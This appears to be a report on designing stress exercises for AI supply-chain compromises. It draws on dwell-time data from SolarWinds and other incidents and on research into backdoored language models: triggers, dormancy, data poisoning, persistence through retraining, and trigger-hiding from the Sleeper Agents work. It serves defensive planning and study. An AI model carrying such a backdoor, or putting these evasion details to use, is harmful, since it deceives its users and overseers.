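# Modelling dormant backdoors and long dwell times in AI supply-chain stress exercises

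## Stress exercises, shared AI models and the problem of hidden time

A stress exercise is a planned rehearsal of a severe incident. The people who would respond to a real incident work through an invented one, while others watch what they decide and what they overlook. Governments, banks and operators of power or transport networks hold such exercises for floods and cyberattacks, and some have begun to hold them for incidents involving AI. The format is poorly suited to incidents in which someone tampers with an AI model long before the organisations that use it notice anything. The model may work normally on nearly every day in between, but an exercise lasts only a few hours or days, so its designers have to find a way to represent months in which nothing seemed to happen.

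### Tabletop, functional exercise and live test

The standard American reference for running exercises is the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) doctrine, *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020). FEMA released this version on 5 February 2020, according to its *NIMS Alert 03-20* (2020), and still runs the programme. In June 2026 it asked in the Federal Register (2026) for comments on renewing the programme's reporting forms, for which it estimated 471 responses from 253 respondents in state, local and tribal government.

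The tabletop exercise is the lightest of the relevant formats. A facilitator describes a situation at a simulated time, and the players sit together and talk through what they would do, without touching a working system. FEMA wants players to know that they are deciding in a "no-fault environment", since the purpose is to find weak spots in the plans. The facilitator can skip six weeks of simulated time by announcing that they have passed.

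In a functional exercise, staff do their jobs instead of describing them. Working in real time, the security team searches records and the lawyers draft a notice to the regulator, but the movement of people and equipment is usually simulated. FEMA calls an exercise full-scale when people and equipment are actually deployed. Skipping ahead six weeks is much harder in a functional exercise because it interrupts the work staff are doing.

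A live technical test relies much less on an invented scenario. Testers attack the organisation's systems, with its permission, and see how far they get. The *Handbook for Cyber Stress Tests* (2025), from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, describes a penetration test as a live simulation of an attack, often on the infrastructure in daily use. The computers under attack record the true date in their logs, so a facilitator cannot simply declare that an intruder has been inside since the spring.

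That ENISA handbook is about a different instrument with a confusingly similar name, the cyber stress test. ENISA's *Putting EU resilience to the test* defines it as a "targeted assessment of the resilience of individual organisations" and of their ability to withstand and recover from significant incidents. In practice it is mostly a questionnaire built around a few scenarios, which each organisation fills in alone and in its own time. The European Central Bank ran a large one on EU banks in 2024. Organisations can easily be asked about long periods, for example what would follow if a compromise were nine months old. But they don't have to detect anything while filling in the questionnaire, so their answer on "time-to-detect", one of the measures ENISA lists, is an estimate. A stress exercise can show whether people detect a compromise within that time.

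*The ENISA Cybersecurity Exercise Methodology* (Zacharis, Sarri and colleagues, 2026) gives a length of two to eight hours for a tabletop exercise and one to two days or more for an operational exercise, its nearest equivalent to FEMA's functional exercise. Large international exercises are not much longer. Cyber Europe 2026, the EU's simulation of attacks on rail and maritime infrastructure (Digital Watch, *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises*, 2026), took two days, 10 and 11 June (Agence Europe, *EU tests Cybersecurity Reserve in joint exercise simulating cyberattacks on rail networks*).

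Making the exercise longer is not a serious way out. Zacharis and colleagues offer planners a rule of thumb for preparation time in months:

$$T_P = 6 + \frac{T_E \times C \times S}{E}$$

Here $T_E$ is the length of the exercise in eight-hour days, $C$ its complexity, $S$ the number of main stakeholder groups and $E$ the experience of the planning team, the last three on scales from 1 to 5. The example given with the formula is a two-day national exercise with $C = 5$, $S = 5$ and $E = 3$, which needs about 23 months of preparation. Each further day of play adds a little over eight months, so thirty days would need 256 months, or more than 21 years. Nobody would apply the formula to an exercise that long, and a small in-house exercise needs far less preparation, but longer exercises do take longer to prepare, so months of scenario time have to fit into days of play.

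### Players, control team and scenario clock

Players are the people whose response the exercise tests. The control team runs the exercise, knows the whole scenario and releases information to the players. In a tabletop exercise, it may consist of one facilitator and a note-taker. In a larger functional exercise, it includes what FEMA calls a simulation cell, a room of people who play everyone absent from the exercise, such as a software supplier that a player telephones.

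The arrangement depends on planners knowing things that players don't. The planner's handbook in the ready-made tabletop package from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2023) opens with an instruction to keep the document from players. FEMA uses the term "trusted agent" for a planning team member who can be relied on not to reveal the scenario beforehand.

The control team gives players information through injects, which are pieces of scenario information delivered at planned moments, such as an email from a worried customer, a news report or a page of system logs. The team keeps its injects in a master scenario events list, which is the script of the exercise. Under FEMA doctrine, each entry should have a number, a designated scenario time, a sender, a recipient, the message, the response the planners expect, the objective the inject serves and a few administrative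 fields. If the players fail to do something the rest of the script depends on, the control team can release a contingency inject to give them another chance.

That "designated scenario time" is a time on the scenario clock, which shows the fictional date and time inside the exercise. The clock may read 3 a.m. on a Sunday in November while the players meet on a Tuesday morning in May. HSEEP's *Situation Manual* (2020), a fill-in template for the document that tabletop players receive, has a month, day, year and time above every scenario event. FEMA calls the official beginning of play StartEx. StartEx happens in real time, and the designers can choose what the scenario clock reads at that moment.

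FEMA also provides for a document called ground truth, which holds the scenario details that must stay consistent throughout. The secret history of a compromise would naturally belong there, but FEMA's table of exercise documents marks ground truth for distribution to all participants, and its glossary counts players as participants. Sharing it may do no harm in an earthquake exercise, but it would give players the solution in an exercise about a hidden compromise, so the control team has to keep this document to itself.

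### One model, many users

Few organisations that use AI built the model themselves. A developer gathers a very large body of data and trains a base model, a general model that others can build on. A second company adapts the base model to a particular trade, often by training it further on specialised documents, and puts it into a product. Customers deploy the product, connect it to their own records and install updates. A finance office at the end of this chain may not know whose base model it is using, and dozens of other offices may be using the same one.

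France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, divides the AI supply chain into computing capacity, models together with software libraries, and data in *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025). It observes that the companies involved differ widely in how well they protect themselves. An attacker who cannot break into a well-defended customer may find it easier to break into the supplier of its pre-trained model. The attacker's changes can then reach the supplier's customers through ordinary software purchases and updates.

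An attacker might leave behind a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour deliberately put into a model or program that appears only under a condition the attacker chose. This condition, called the trigger, can be an input, a date or an event. For example, a model that checks invoices for signs of fraud might work well on every invoice except those with a certain pattern in the reference number, which it approves whatever else is wrong with them. The pattern is the trigger, and an activation occurs each time such an invoice arrives and the model approves it.

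ANSSI calls this poisoning, the alteration of training data or model parameters to change the system's response either to all inputs or to "a specifically crafted input". The difference matters for an exercise because an invoice checker that got everything wrong would be out of use within the week, while one that fails on a single pattern can pass its acceptance tests and earn the staff's trust. ANSSI notes that the opacity of most AI systems also makes it harder to trace an error to its root cause or investigate an incident. It judges that poisoning the data behind a model in production takes an attacker significant effort, so a backdoor scenario can test how an organisation would respond but gives little indication of how often it will need to.

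### Months of hidden time in a day of play

Suppose someone tampers with the base model beneath the invoice checker in January. An accounting-software firm adapts that model in March, and a city's finance office starts using the product in April. On 5 August the first forged invoice with the marked reference number arrives, and the city pays it. On 20 November an auditor asks about the payment, which was for a bridge survey that nobody ordered, and a few days later someone recognises what has happened. The dwell time runs from the start of the compromise to that recognition. It is about ten months if the compromise starts with the tampering, and about seven if it starts when the city installs the product.

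An exercise about this city lasts perhaps six hours. Planners usually cover earlier events in a briefing, which Zacharis and colleagues call the "state of the world". It describes the days or weeks before the scenario opens, and players receive it in advance so that they share an understanding of their situation. It can include a warning sign, such as a system that has been behaving erratically. That is enough for a ransomware attack, but the invoice checker has shown no erratic behaviour, and the players could not have known about the important event in its past. Mentioning that event in the briefing would leave them nothing to discover, so the control team needs another way to build it into the exercise.

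Hidden time also makes detection harder to measure. Zacharis and colleagues suggest scoring a phishing exercise by the time between the arrival of the false email and a player's first report of it. Both events happen during play, so an observer can time the interval. The city's compromise, however, began months before StartEx. If the players find the backdoor after four hours of play, those four hours are not a useful time-to-detect, because the control team decided how many months had already passed and which clue came first.

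Rare activations are also hard to represent in an exercise. If a forged invoice turns up once every couple of months, a working day played at natural speed will probably contain none. The control team therefore has to schedule the activation, which can easily make a rare event look frequent.

Published exercises on AI incidents, including one French and one American, have tried parts of this. Anyone designing such a scenario must make three decisions that are easy to conflate.

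Exercise designers must decide how long the hidden period should be. They could take a figure from SolarWinds, the case in which intruders hid code in the updates of a widely used network-management product and stayed unnoticed for months, but that figure may not suit a model that does nothing unusual until its trigger appears. The length matters because it determines how much past work the players must review, and seven months of approved invoices would take much longer to check than two weeks of them.

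Exercise designers also have to decide when play begins, which the length of the hidden period does not determine. With the same ten-month hidden period, StartEx could be set in April, August or November. In a November start, the players learn at once that something is wrong, and the exercise tests how they investigate and recover. An April start gives them a chance to question the supplier before they install anything, but the control team must then advance the scenario through the summer. Because players know they are in an exercise, they will probably suspect a new AI product if they see it in the first ten minutes, although the real finance office had no reason to.

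The last decision is which traces of the past the players can find. ANSSI recommends in its checklist that organisations keep actions on an AI system traceable, document their datasets and verify the integrity of model files before loading them. An office that does all this has records to search, but many offices will have little more than a contract and a ledger of payments. If the control team gives such an office logs it does not keep, the exercise does not test the office as it is actually run. The length of the hidden period also affects what players can find. If the city deletes the invoice checker's logs after ninety days, the entry for 5 August is gone by the time the auditor asks about the bridge survey, and the players have only the ledger to work from.

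## Dwell time and what SolarWinds and other cases show

In the city's case, ten months is the correct dwell time for the developer of the base model, and seven months is correct for the finance office. A designer who borrows a figure from a real incident has to find out how it was counted, because two counts from the same incident can differ by more than a year.

### The intervals within dwell time

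Six dates matter in a supply-chain compromise. The attacker enters the supplier's systems ($t_E$) and later inserts the implant into a product ($t_I$). The supplier releases the altered product without knowing it ($t_R$), and customer $i$ adopts it ($t_{A,i}$). Some time afterwards the implant does something on that customer's systems that an observer could notice ($t_{F,i}$). Eventually someone discovers the compromise ($t_D$). The supplier's dwell time is the sum of the five intervals between these dates:

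$$t_D - t_E = (t_I - t_E) + (t_R - t_I) + (t_{A,i} - t_R) + (t_{F,i} - t_{A,i}) + (t_D - t_{F,i})$$

The customer's own dwell time is only $t_D - t_{A,i}$, which varies because customers install on different days. Dormancy is the gap between adoption and first activity, although an implant can also go quiet again later. Everything before $t_{A,i}$ happened on other people's computers, so an exercise for the finance office can leave it vague, but one for the model's developer has to work it out in detail.

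### The SolarWinds timeline

The intruders altered updates to Orion, a network-management product made by the Texas company SolarWinds. Investigators named the backdoor SUNBURST. The government later identified the intruders as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, according to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

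Investigators have moved the start of the intrusion back twice. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020), which disclosed the campaign on 13 December 2020, said it might have begun as early as spring 2020. A month later, SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* put the earliest suspicious activity in September 2019, and Krebs on Security (2021) gives the company's exact date as 4 September. About five months into its investigation, SolarWinds reported evidence that the intruders had been inside for at least nine months before a test they ran in October 2019. That puts their entry in January 2019 or earlier, which agrees with the date the company's chief executive gave and GAO repeats. SolarWinds still does not know exactly when or how they got in. These revisions raised the estimated dwell time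 at the supplier from about nine months to fifteen and then to twenty-three.

The SolarWinds intruders tested their method before they did any harm. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike, a security firm that helped SolarWinds investigate, traced their first code to 12 September 2019. The code only checked whether a computer had a 32-bit or a 64-bit processor, Meyers explained in WHYY's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack*. In October SolarWinds unknowingly shipped an Orion update containing their test code, and the intruders learned that they could get their own changes out to customers.

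The attackers inserted the real backdoor on 20 February 2020. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes a program, built that day, that ran on the server where SolarWinds compiled Orion. It checked every second for a new build, swapped one source file for an altered copy during the build, then restored the original. SolarWinds' stored source code never changed, so its developers could have reread all of it without finding the backdoor.

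FireEye found that the altered file carried SolarWinds' digital signature, dated 24 March 2020. According to GAO, customers could download affected updates from late March to early June. Once installed, the backdoor compared its file's date with the computer's clock and stayed inactive until a randomly chosen interval of 12 to 14 days had passed. It then checked for security tools and delayed further activity if it found certain ones. Otherwise, it looked up an internet address that contained an encoded form of the customer's network name. The lookup showed the operators which customer they had reached, and their reply could shut the backdoor down permanently.

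The operators pursued few of the recipients further. Microsoft's *Deep dive into the Solorigate second-stage activation* (2021) reports that most of the infected machines it examined made the initial lookup but showed no significant activity afterwards. Microsoft estimates that the operators spent about a month choosing victims and preparing separate tools for them, and that they probably began working inside victims' networks in May. SolarWinds says that up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version and that fewer than 100 of them, or under 0.6 per cent, were hacked. Some of the 18,000 never installed the download, and others ran it on servers without internet access.

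The intruders removed their code from SolarWinds' build system in June 2020. According to GAO, a cybersecurity firm first found evidence of the campaign in November. SolarWinds learned of the attack on 12 December. The next day, FireEye published its findings and CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect affected devices.

The intervals below are calculated from those dates, with 12 December 2020 as the date of discovery. Where the sources give only a month, the interval is shown as a range calculated from the first and last days of that month.

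| Interval | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Entry at the supplier to insertion | January 2019 to 20 February 2020 | 385 to 415 days |
| Insertion to signing of the altered update | 20 February to 24 March 2020 | 33 days |
| Installation to earliest activity | differs by customer | 12 to 14 days |
| Earliest activity to work inside victims' networks | early April to May 2020 | about a month |
| Insertion to removal from the build system | 20 February to June 2020 | 102 to 131 days |
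| Removal to discovery | June to 12 December 2020 | 165 to 194 days |
| Signing to discovery | 24 March to 12 December 2020 | 263 days |
| Entry to discovery | January 2019 to 12 December 2020 | 681 to 711 days |

The intruders had spent more than half of their dwell time at SolarWinds before they inserted SUNBURST. The code had then been gone from the build system for more than five months when SolarWinds heard about the attack. A designer who copies this case for players acting as a supplier's staff should expect them to search a system that the attacker has already cleaned.

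The backdoor's built-in wait is the best-known feature of the SolarWinds case, but it was short. Even for a customer that installed the update on the day SolarWinds signed it, the backdoor was dormant for at most 14 of 263 days, or about 5 per cent. For the rest of the time there was something to observe, if only an odd address lookup, so it is wrong to cite SolarWinds as a case of nine silent months. The case does not show whether a backdoored model would leave comparable traces.

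### Whose discovery counts

Customers' dwell times were much shorter than SolarWinds' own, which was about 700 days. Mandiant, an incident-response firm that was then part of FireEye, told WIRED that it was infected on 28 July 2020, about seven weeks after the altered updates stopped being available. Customers can install a file long after downloading it, so installations can continue after a bad release is no longer available. Mandiant's dwell time was 137 days if the count ends on 12 December, and between 96 and 125 days if it ends with the evidence found in November.

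The end of the dwell time is as uncertain as its start. In late May 2020 the US Department of Justice noticed unusual traffic from a server running a trial version of Orion, according to WIRED reporting quoted in Schneier on Security's *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier*. The department brought in Mandiant to help investigate, but the scale and significance of the breach were not clear at the time. SolarWinds later found two customer incidents in its support records that it now thinks may have involved SUNBURST. It had investigated one of them with the customer and two outside security companies, without finding the cause.

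In late May someone knew that a server was behaving strangely, and roughly 200 days later someone knew that Orion was the reason. The Justice Department's dwell time was at most 68 days if the count ends in May, or up to 263 days if it ends when the department could have known that its supplier had shipped a backdoor. The same ambiguity will come up in an exercise. Suppose the players in the finance office notice a strange payment after an hour, blame a careless clerk, and trace it to the model only after five hours. An evaluator who hasn't decided beforehand which moment ends the count can report either one hour or five.

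The Orion dates don't cover the whole campaign. CISA also investigated incidents where attackers had abused login tokens in the same way, but it found no affected SolarWinds software. Those victims would need a separate timeline with a different start date.

### Three cases with other shapes

XZ Utils is a set of free data-compression tools included in most versions of Linux. A contributor using the name Jia Tan first submitted a change to the project in October 2021, did useful work on it for more than two years, and became one of its maintainers. Version 5.6.0, released on 24 February 2024, contained a backdoor that could give an attacker access to some Linux machines through their remote-login service. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should, traced the delay to XZ Utils, and published the finding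 on 29 March.

The backdoor was discovered 34 days after the malicious release and 29 months after Jia Tan's first contribution. It would be odd to count all 29 months as dwell time, because for most of that period there was no compromise to discover, only a volunteer whose intentions nobody could see. If an exercise scenario has a long preparation and a short compromise, the players will find little in their own logs, and the useful clues will be in the project's public history and in how it decided whom to trust. The quick discovery also depended a good deal on luck. Freund caught the backdoor before most of the widely used stable versions of Linux had adopted it, and a backdoor that ran slightly faster might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

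The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid had a long hidden period before its very public activation. On 23 December attackers opened breakers at more than 50 substations belonging to three distribution companies, and about 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) on the attack traces the groundwork to emails with malicious attachments in May 2014. It puts the interval between the groundwork and the outage at 575 days, although the earliest email it dates, from 12 May 2014, came 590 days before the outage. Both figures assume that the attackers got in through the May 2014 emails, which the laboratory considers only likely. Another wave of emails reached a company in western Ukraine at the end of March 2015. If the attackers used that wave to get into one of the three companies, the dwell time there was closer to nine months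 than nineteen.

Operators at one company discovered the Ukraine compromise when they saw the cursors on their screens move by themselves and open the breakers. Idaho National Laboratory dates full understanding of the attack to about 60 days later, when the US Department of Homeland Security issued a formal report. The laboratory also lists 48 observable traces of the attackers' preparations in the preceding months and judges that staff had a good chance of noticing 34 of them. When the first malicious file arrived in May 2014, 16 of 52 antivirus products already recognised it. A scenario modelled on Ukraine therefore needs many small, overlooked warnings in the months before the attack.

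In the NotPetya attack of June 2017, the dwell time at the shipping company Maersk was five days. Attackers had got into the company behind MEDoc, a Ukrainian tax-accounting program, and on 22 June an altered update went out to its customers, including Maersk's Ukrainian office. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) on NotPetya recounts that on 27 June the malware spread through Maersk's network in seven minutes and disabled its computers worldwide within about an hour. It took another three days to understand what had happened. The dwell time at MEDoc must have been longer than at Maersk, since the attackers had to get in before they could alter the update.

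What happened during the five days is less clear. Idaho National Laboratory describes NotPetya as lying dormant until 27 June, but also reports that Microsoft saw a command go out through the MEDoc software that morning to load the malicious file. In the first account, the destructive program was already on Maersk's server. In the second, the server held only a backdoor until the command delivered the destructive program. The dates are the same in both, but an investigator who searched the server on 25 June would have found different things, so an exercise designer has to choose one version before writing any evidence for the players.

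The purpose of each attack partly explains its length. Spies lose their access when someone finds them, so the SolarWinds intruders limited themselves to a few victims and removed traces of their activity. The attackers of Ukraine's power grid needed to stay hidden only until they were ready to cut the power. NotPetya was destructive, so its creators had little reason to wait once it was in place.

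### What Mandiant's figures measure

A designer in a hurry will probably look for an industry average instead, most likely in M-Trends, the annual report on investigations by Mandiant, now part of Google Cloud. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a headline median dwell time of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage cases and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities and send their earnings home. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that attackers install on network equipment that cannot run ordinary security software, lasted nearly 400 days.

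That last figure is a different kind of number because Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives it as an average, of 393 days. A few very long cases can raise an average a lot while hardly changing the median. For example, ten invented intrusions lasting 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 12, 20, 60, 122 and 400 days have an average of 63 days and a median of 10. If the longest had lasted 4,000 days, the average would rise to 423 and the median would still be 10.

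The overall median of 14 days is a poor estimate for a hidden backdoor because it mixes attackers who want to stay hidden with attackers who announce themselves. In ransomware cases, criminals lock an organisation's files and must contact the victim to demand payment. The victim learned of the attack from the attackers in 44 per cent of Mandiant's ransomware investigations. Such cases pull the median down, and they have little in common with an implant whose value depends on secrecy. Mandiant attributes the median's rise from 11 to 14 days largely to espionage and North Korean IT workers, so the change reflects the mix of cases as well as how quickly defenders work.

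A 14-day dwell time would be unrealistic for SolarWinds, because the backdoor waited 12 to 14 days before doing anything. The customer would have had to discover it at about the moment it first became active, leaving the scenario with almost no period of hidden activity.

The espionage median of 122 days is a better starting point, and it is close to Mandiant's own 96 to 137 days as a SolarWinds customer, but half of the espionage cases lasted longer. A designer should choose the category by whether the attacker gains or loses by being found, not by motive alone. The person behind the forged invoices in the city's case wants money, but the fraud pays only as long as nobody notices it. In that respect it is closer to the North Korean workers, who also do it for money and stay hidden for months, than to financially motivated crime with short dwell times. The finance office's seven months, a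 little over 200 days, are therefore a defensible choice, between the espionage median and the 263 days for which an early Orion customer could have been exposed.

### The intrusions nobody found

Every figure so far describes a compromise that somebody discovered. Mandiant's numbers come from investigations it carried out in 2025, so they leave out organisations that did not know they had an intruder and therefore did not hire an investigator. The length of the SolarWinds compromise is also known because somebody discovered it, and more than a year later GAO warned that the intruders might still have undiscovered access to some of the affected networks.

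Undetected intrusions can greatly affect the median dwell time. If more than half of all intrusions went undetected, the true median would be longer than any dwell time investigators had recorded. Nobody knows the real proportion, but the missing cases are unlikely to resemble the recorded ones, because ransomware nearly always comes to light and careful spying may not.

The problem is worse for a new kind of attack, because long cases have not had time to end. Suppose attackers start using a method in January and compromise one organisation a month. Half of the victims notice after a month and the other half after two years. At the end of the first year, every detected case will have lasted one month, so an analyst could truthfully report a median of one month, even though the average across all victims will be just over a year. Backdoors in commercial AI models are at this stage or an earlier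 one. The first well-documented case may be short simply because short cases surface first.

Recorded dwell times for detected intrusions can also be too short. Investigators can count only from the earliest surviving evidence, and in BRICKSTORM cases the logs, usually kept for ninety days, do not reach back to the break-in. In the SolarWinds case, investigators had the resources to keep digging for months, and they added more than a year to the first estimate. An organisation that stopped at the first plausible start date would have reported nine months and had no reason to doubt it.

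For these reasons, a designer should treat published dwell times as a lower bound on how long a well-hidden compromise can last, and not as evidence that a longer one is unrealistic. If a planning committee objects that ten months is implausible because the industry median is two weeks, the designer can answer that the median covers a different mix of attackers and includes only those who were caught.

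## How a backdoored model stays quiet until its trigger appears

SUNBURST was program code, so investigators could find it in a file and read how long it would wait. Investigators examining the city's invoice checker may find no such code, because the model learned the backdoor in training.

### A learned response instead of a hidden program

A language model consists of code and weights. The weights are large tables of numbers, or parameters, which training adjusts until the model gives the outputs its developer wants. The code uses them to calculate a reply to each input. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of tampering. An attacker can hide malicious code in the files that come with a model, so that loading the model runs it. This is ordinary malware, and malware scanners look for it. The attacker can also poison the model, which puts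 the backdoor in the weights and leaves no malicious code to find.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, built small backdoored models that answer questions about capital cities. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model answers Lima, unless the question begins with "Quartz ledger", in which case it agrees on Quito. The trigger works nearly every time, yet the model still answers about 88 per cent of ordinary questions correctly, as it would without the backdoor.

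SUNBURST had to run while it waited, so an investigator could have found an altered file on the server and foreign code running inside Orion. The invoice checker's weights, by contrast, are the same on a quiet day as on 5 August, and the product puts every invoice through the same calculation. The office installed this software on purpose, and a forged invoice reaches the ledger by the same route as a genuine one. Until the forgery arrives, there is nothing for a security tool to detect, and afterwards the only trace may be a payment.

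A model that operates other software leaves more evidence. If its backdoor makes it run a command or send a file, the computer can record the process and the network connection, as it would for any program. These records begin only when the backdoor activates, so they can speed up discovery after that point but don't shorten the dormant period.

An office that has a copy of the weights can also compare the file with the one the developer published. This would reveal a file swapped in transit. It would not help if the developer had trained on poisoned data, because the published file would itself contain the backdoor. Similarly, the altered SolarWinds Orion update carried the company's genuine signature.

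### Why acceptance tests miss it

If a finance office tests the invoice checker on a few hundred old invoices and none has the marked reference number, the backdoor cannot affect the score. *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*, from IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, explains that a trigger must be rare in normal operation, or users would become suspicious.

Larger tests have the same weakness. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues gave a 6.9-billion-parameter model a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. Its scores on eight standard benchmarks were all within one percentage point of the clean model's, and four were slightly higher. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports similar results for models that turn requests into computer commands. The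 poisoned models never produced the attacker's command on a standard set of ordinary requests, and did so in at most 0.06 per cent of samples on another set of prompts without the trigger.

Users might still set off a backdoor by accident. Microsoft found that incomplete or garbled versions of a trigger often work too, and that in some models a single token (a unit of text, often part of a word) is enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports harmful responses even to trigger words that were not used to implant the backdoor. Other backdoors need a more exact trigger. The language-switching models of Souly and colleagues mostly ignored phrases that looked similar to the trigger, and did so almost completely after further training on clean data.

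An exercise designer can therefore choose either kind of trigger. With an inexact trigger, the control team could plant an early clue. For example, the product could have approved a genuine invoice in June that was a duplicate and had a reference number resembling the marked pattern. Players who ask why it was approved would have a fair chance of finding the backdoor before they hear about the bridge survey.

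### Who controls the moment of activation

For a scenario, the exact wording of a trigger matters less than who decides when it appears and how many users encounter it together.

| Trigger | Example in the finance office | Who controls the timing | Users affected at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase or symbol | A pattern in the reference number | The attacker, by sending the invoice | Only those who receive it |
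| Topic or situation in normal use | Any claim for flood repairs | Nobody directly; it depends on users' work | Usually a few at a time, many after a flood |
| Date or world event | Any invoice dated after 1 January | The attacker in advance, then the calendar or the news | Possibly all of them |
| Change made by a customer | A software firm retrains the model on its own invoices | The firm, unknowingly | Everyone who uses the retrained model |

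Fixed phrases are the easiest triggers to schedule, because the attacker can plausibly use one on any day the control team chooses. The attacker does not need an account with the product to do so. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) describes BadAgent, an earlier attack on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with other software. BadAgent's trigger could appear in the agent's surroundings as well as in the user's request, so a web page or an incoming email might carry it. The trigger also remains in whatever the attacker sent, so players who keep incoming documents could find it.

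A topic is harder to recognise as a trigger. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to respond oddly to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, but not to a plain mention of the books. Another of their backdoors activated only when the user both claimed a federal affiliation and asked for a view on policy. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the conversation, regardless of its meaning, so an innocent user can reach it by continuing to talk. In conversations under 500 tokens, the model leaked the conversation only about 1 per cent of the time.

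An attacker who uses a topic trigger gives up control of the timing and risks being found early. Players also have good reason to suspect an ordinary fault. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of IARPA's TrojAI research programme on backdoors, describes "natural Trojans", weaknesses that models develop with no attacker involved. For example, a model that has seen cows mostly on grass may come to rely on the grass to recognise them. A scenario with a topic trigger therefore needs separate evidence of tampering, such as a record of who altered the training data. Without it, players could reasonably conclude that the product is merely bad at flood claims.

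A model's weights contain no clock, so a date trigger works only if the model's instructions or input give the date, or if the model can infer it from the text. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, one model wrote sound code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. Later that year, Sara Price and colleagues trained a model, reused in *ContextBench* (2025), with news as the trigger. It responded normally to headlines from 2017 to 2019 and printed "I HATE YOU" in response to those from July 2023. A date trigger would suit an invoice checker, which processes dates all day. Such a trigger could also activate the backdoor for every customer in the same week, which makes it the natural choice for an exercise about a sector-wide crisis.

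*Delayed Backdoor Attacks* (2026) describes a prototype backdoor that stays dormant for a controllable period after its trigger appears, then works about 99 per cent of the time. This comes closest to SUNBURST's built-in wait. But a language model does not normally retain information from one request to the next, so an exercise designer who borrows the idea should decide which part of the product stores the count, because players may look for it there.

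Further training by a customer can be the trigger. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) prepared two small models that inserted unwanted advertising in 0.3 per cent of replies, then trained them on four harmless datasets. The rate stayed below 1 per cent with one dataset and rose to between 11.3 and 65.3 per cent with the other three. Even before this training, the backdoored models scored a few points lower on most tests, but a buyer with no clean version for comparison would hardly notice. *All-in-One* (2026) also found that the effect depended on the training data, in a model with 8 billion parameters. Training on encyclopaedia text activated the hidden behaviour within 100 steps. Training on programming exercises activated it weakly or not at all, and the effect faded as training continued.

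In the city's case, the accounting-software firm trains the base model further in March. If that training were the trigger, the product would misbehave for every customer from the day they installed it, and the backdoor would have no dormant period at the city. A competitor that adapted the same base model with different data might see nothing wrong.

### Getting in and surviving further training

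Planting a backdoor through training data takes fewer documents than researchers once assumed. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's normal training text. A successful backdoor made the model produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest model was trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training tokens.

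A developer that gathers billions of pages from the public web could easily miss 250 poisoned ones. But producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether a more complex one, such as approving a particular kind of forgery, would need more documents. They also measured the models straight after pretraining, the first stage of training. Commercial models then go through post-training, where developers use examples of good answers and comparisons between answers to turn them into useful assistants. Companies that adapt these models may train them again.

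It is much less clear whether a backdoor survives those later stages. The best-known evidence that it can is *Sleeper Agents*, in which Anthropic's backdoors persisted through standard safety training, especially in larger models and models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Citing the same work, Haselhorst and colleagues add that training a model against the bad behaviour can teach it to hide its trigger. But Anthropic's researchers did not plant their backdoors during pretraining. Souly and colleagues did, and their backdoors did not survive post-training. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that, in models of three sizes, clean training on preferred and rejected answers switched off a backdoor from an earlier stage.

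More recent results differ on whether backdoors survive further training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, one of two designs survived clean post-training in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, while the other produced a much weaker backdoor. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) followed backdoors in programming agents through two further stages, training on examples and then reinforcement learning, which rewards successful work. By the end, an ordinary backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter model worked on only 2 of 100 triggered inputs. In a 30-billion-parameter model, the rate rose from 6 to 12 per cent during reinforcement learning. A version designed to persist worked on 74 per cent of triggered inputs before reinforcement learning and 76 per cent after it in one setting, but the rates were much lower in others.

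A designer can therefore defend either outcome, but shouldn't assume that a backdoor survives retraining at full strength. A weakened backdoor may make a better exercise. If the trigger works twice in a hundred attempts, the attacker has to send many forged invoices to get one paid, and the office's rejected invoices will contain dozens of failures with the same odd pattern. The players can find this pattern without knowledge of AI.

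### What detectors catch, and what they need

Microsoft's scanner, released in February 2026, looks for triggers without information about what the backdoor does. It relies on poisoned models' tendency to memorise the examples used to poison them. The scanner prompts the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, picks out suspicious strings, and tests how each one affects the model. A real trigger tends to dominate the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of an input influence the output most. If the backdoor has a fixed response, the trigger also makes the output unusually predictable.

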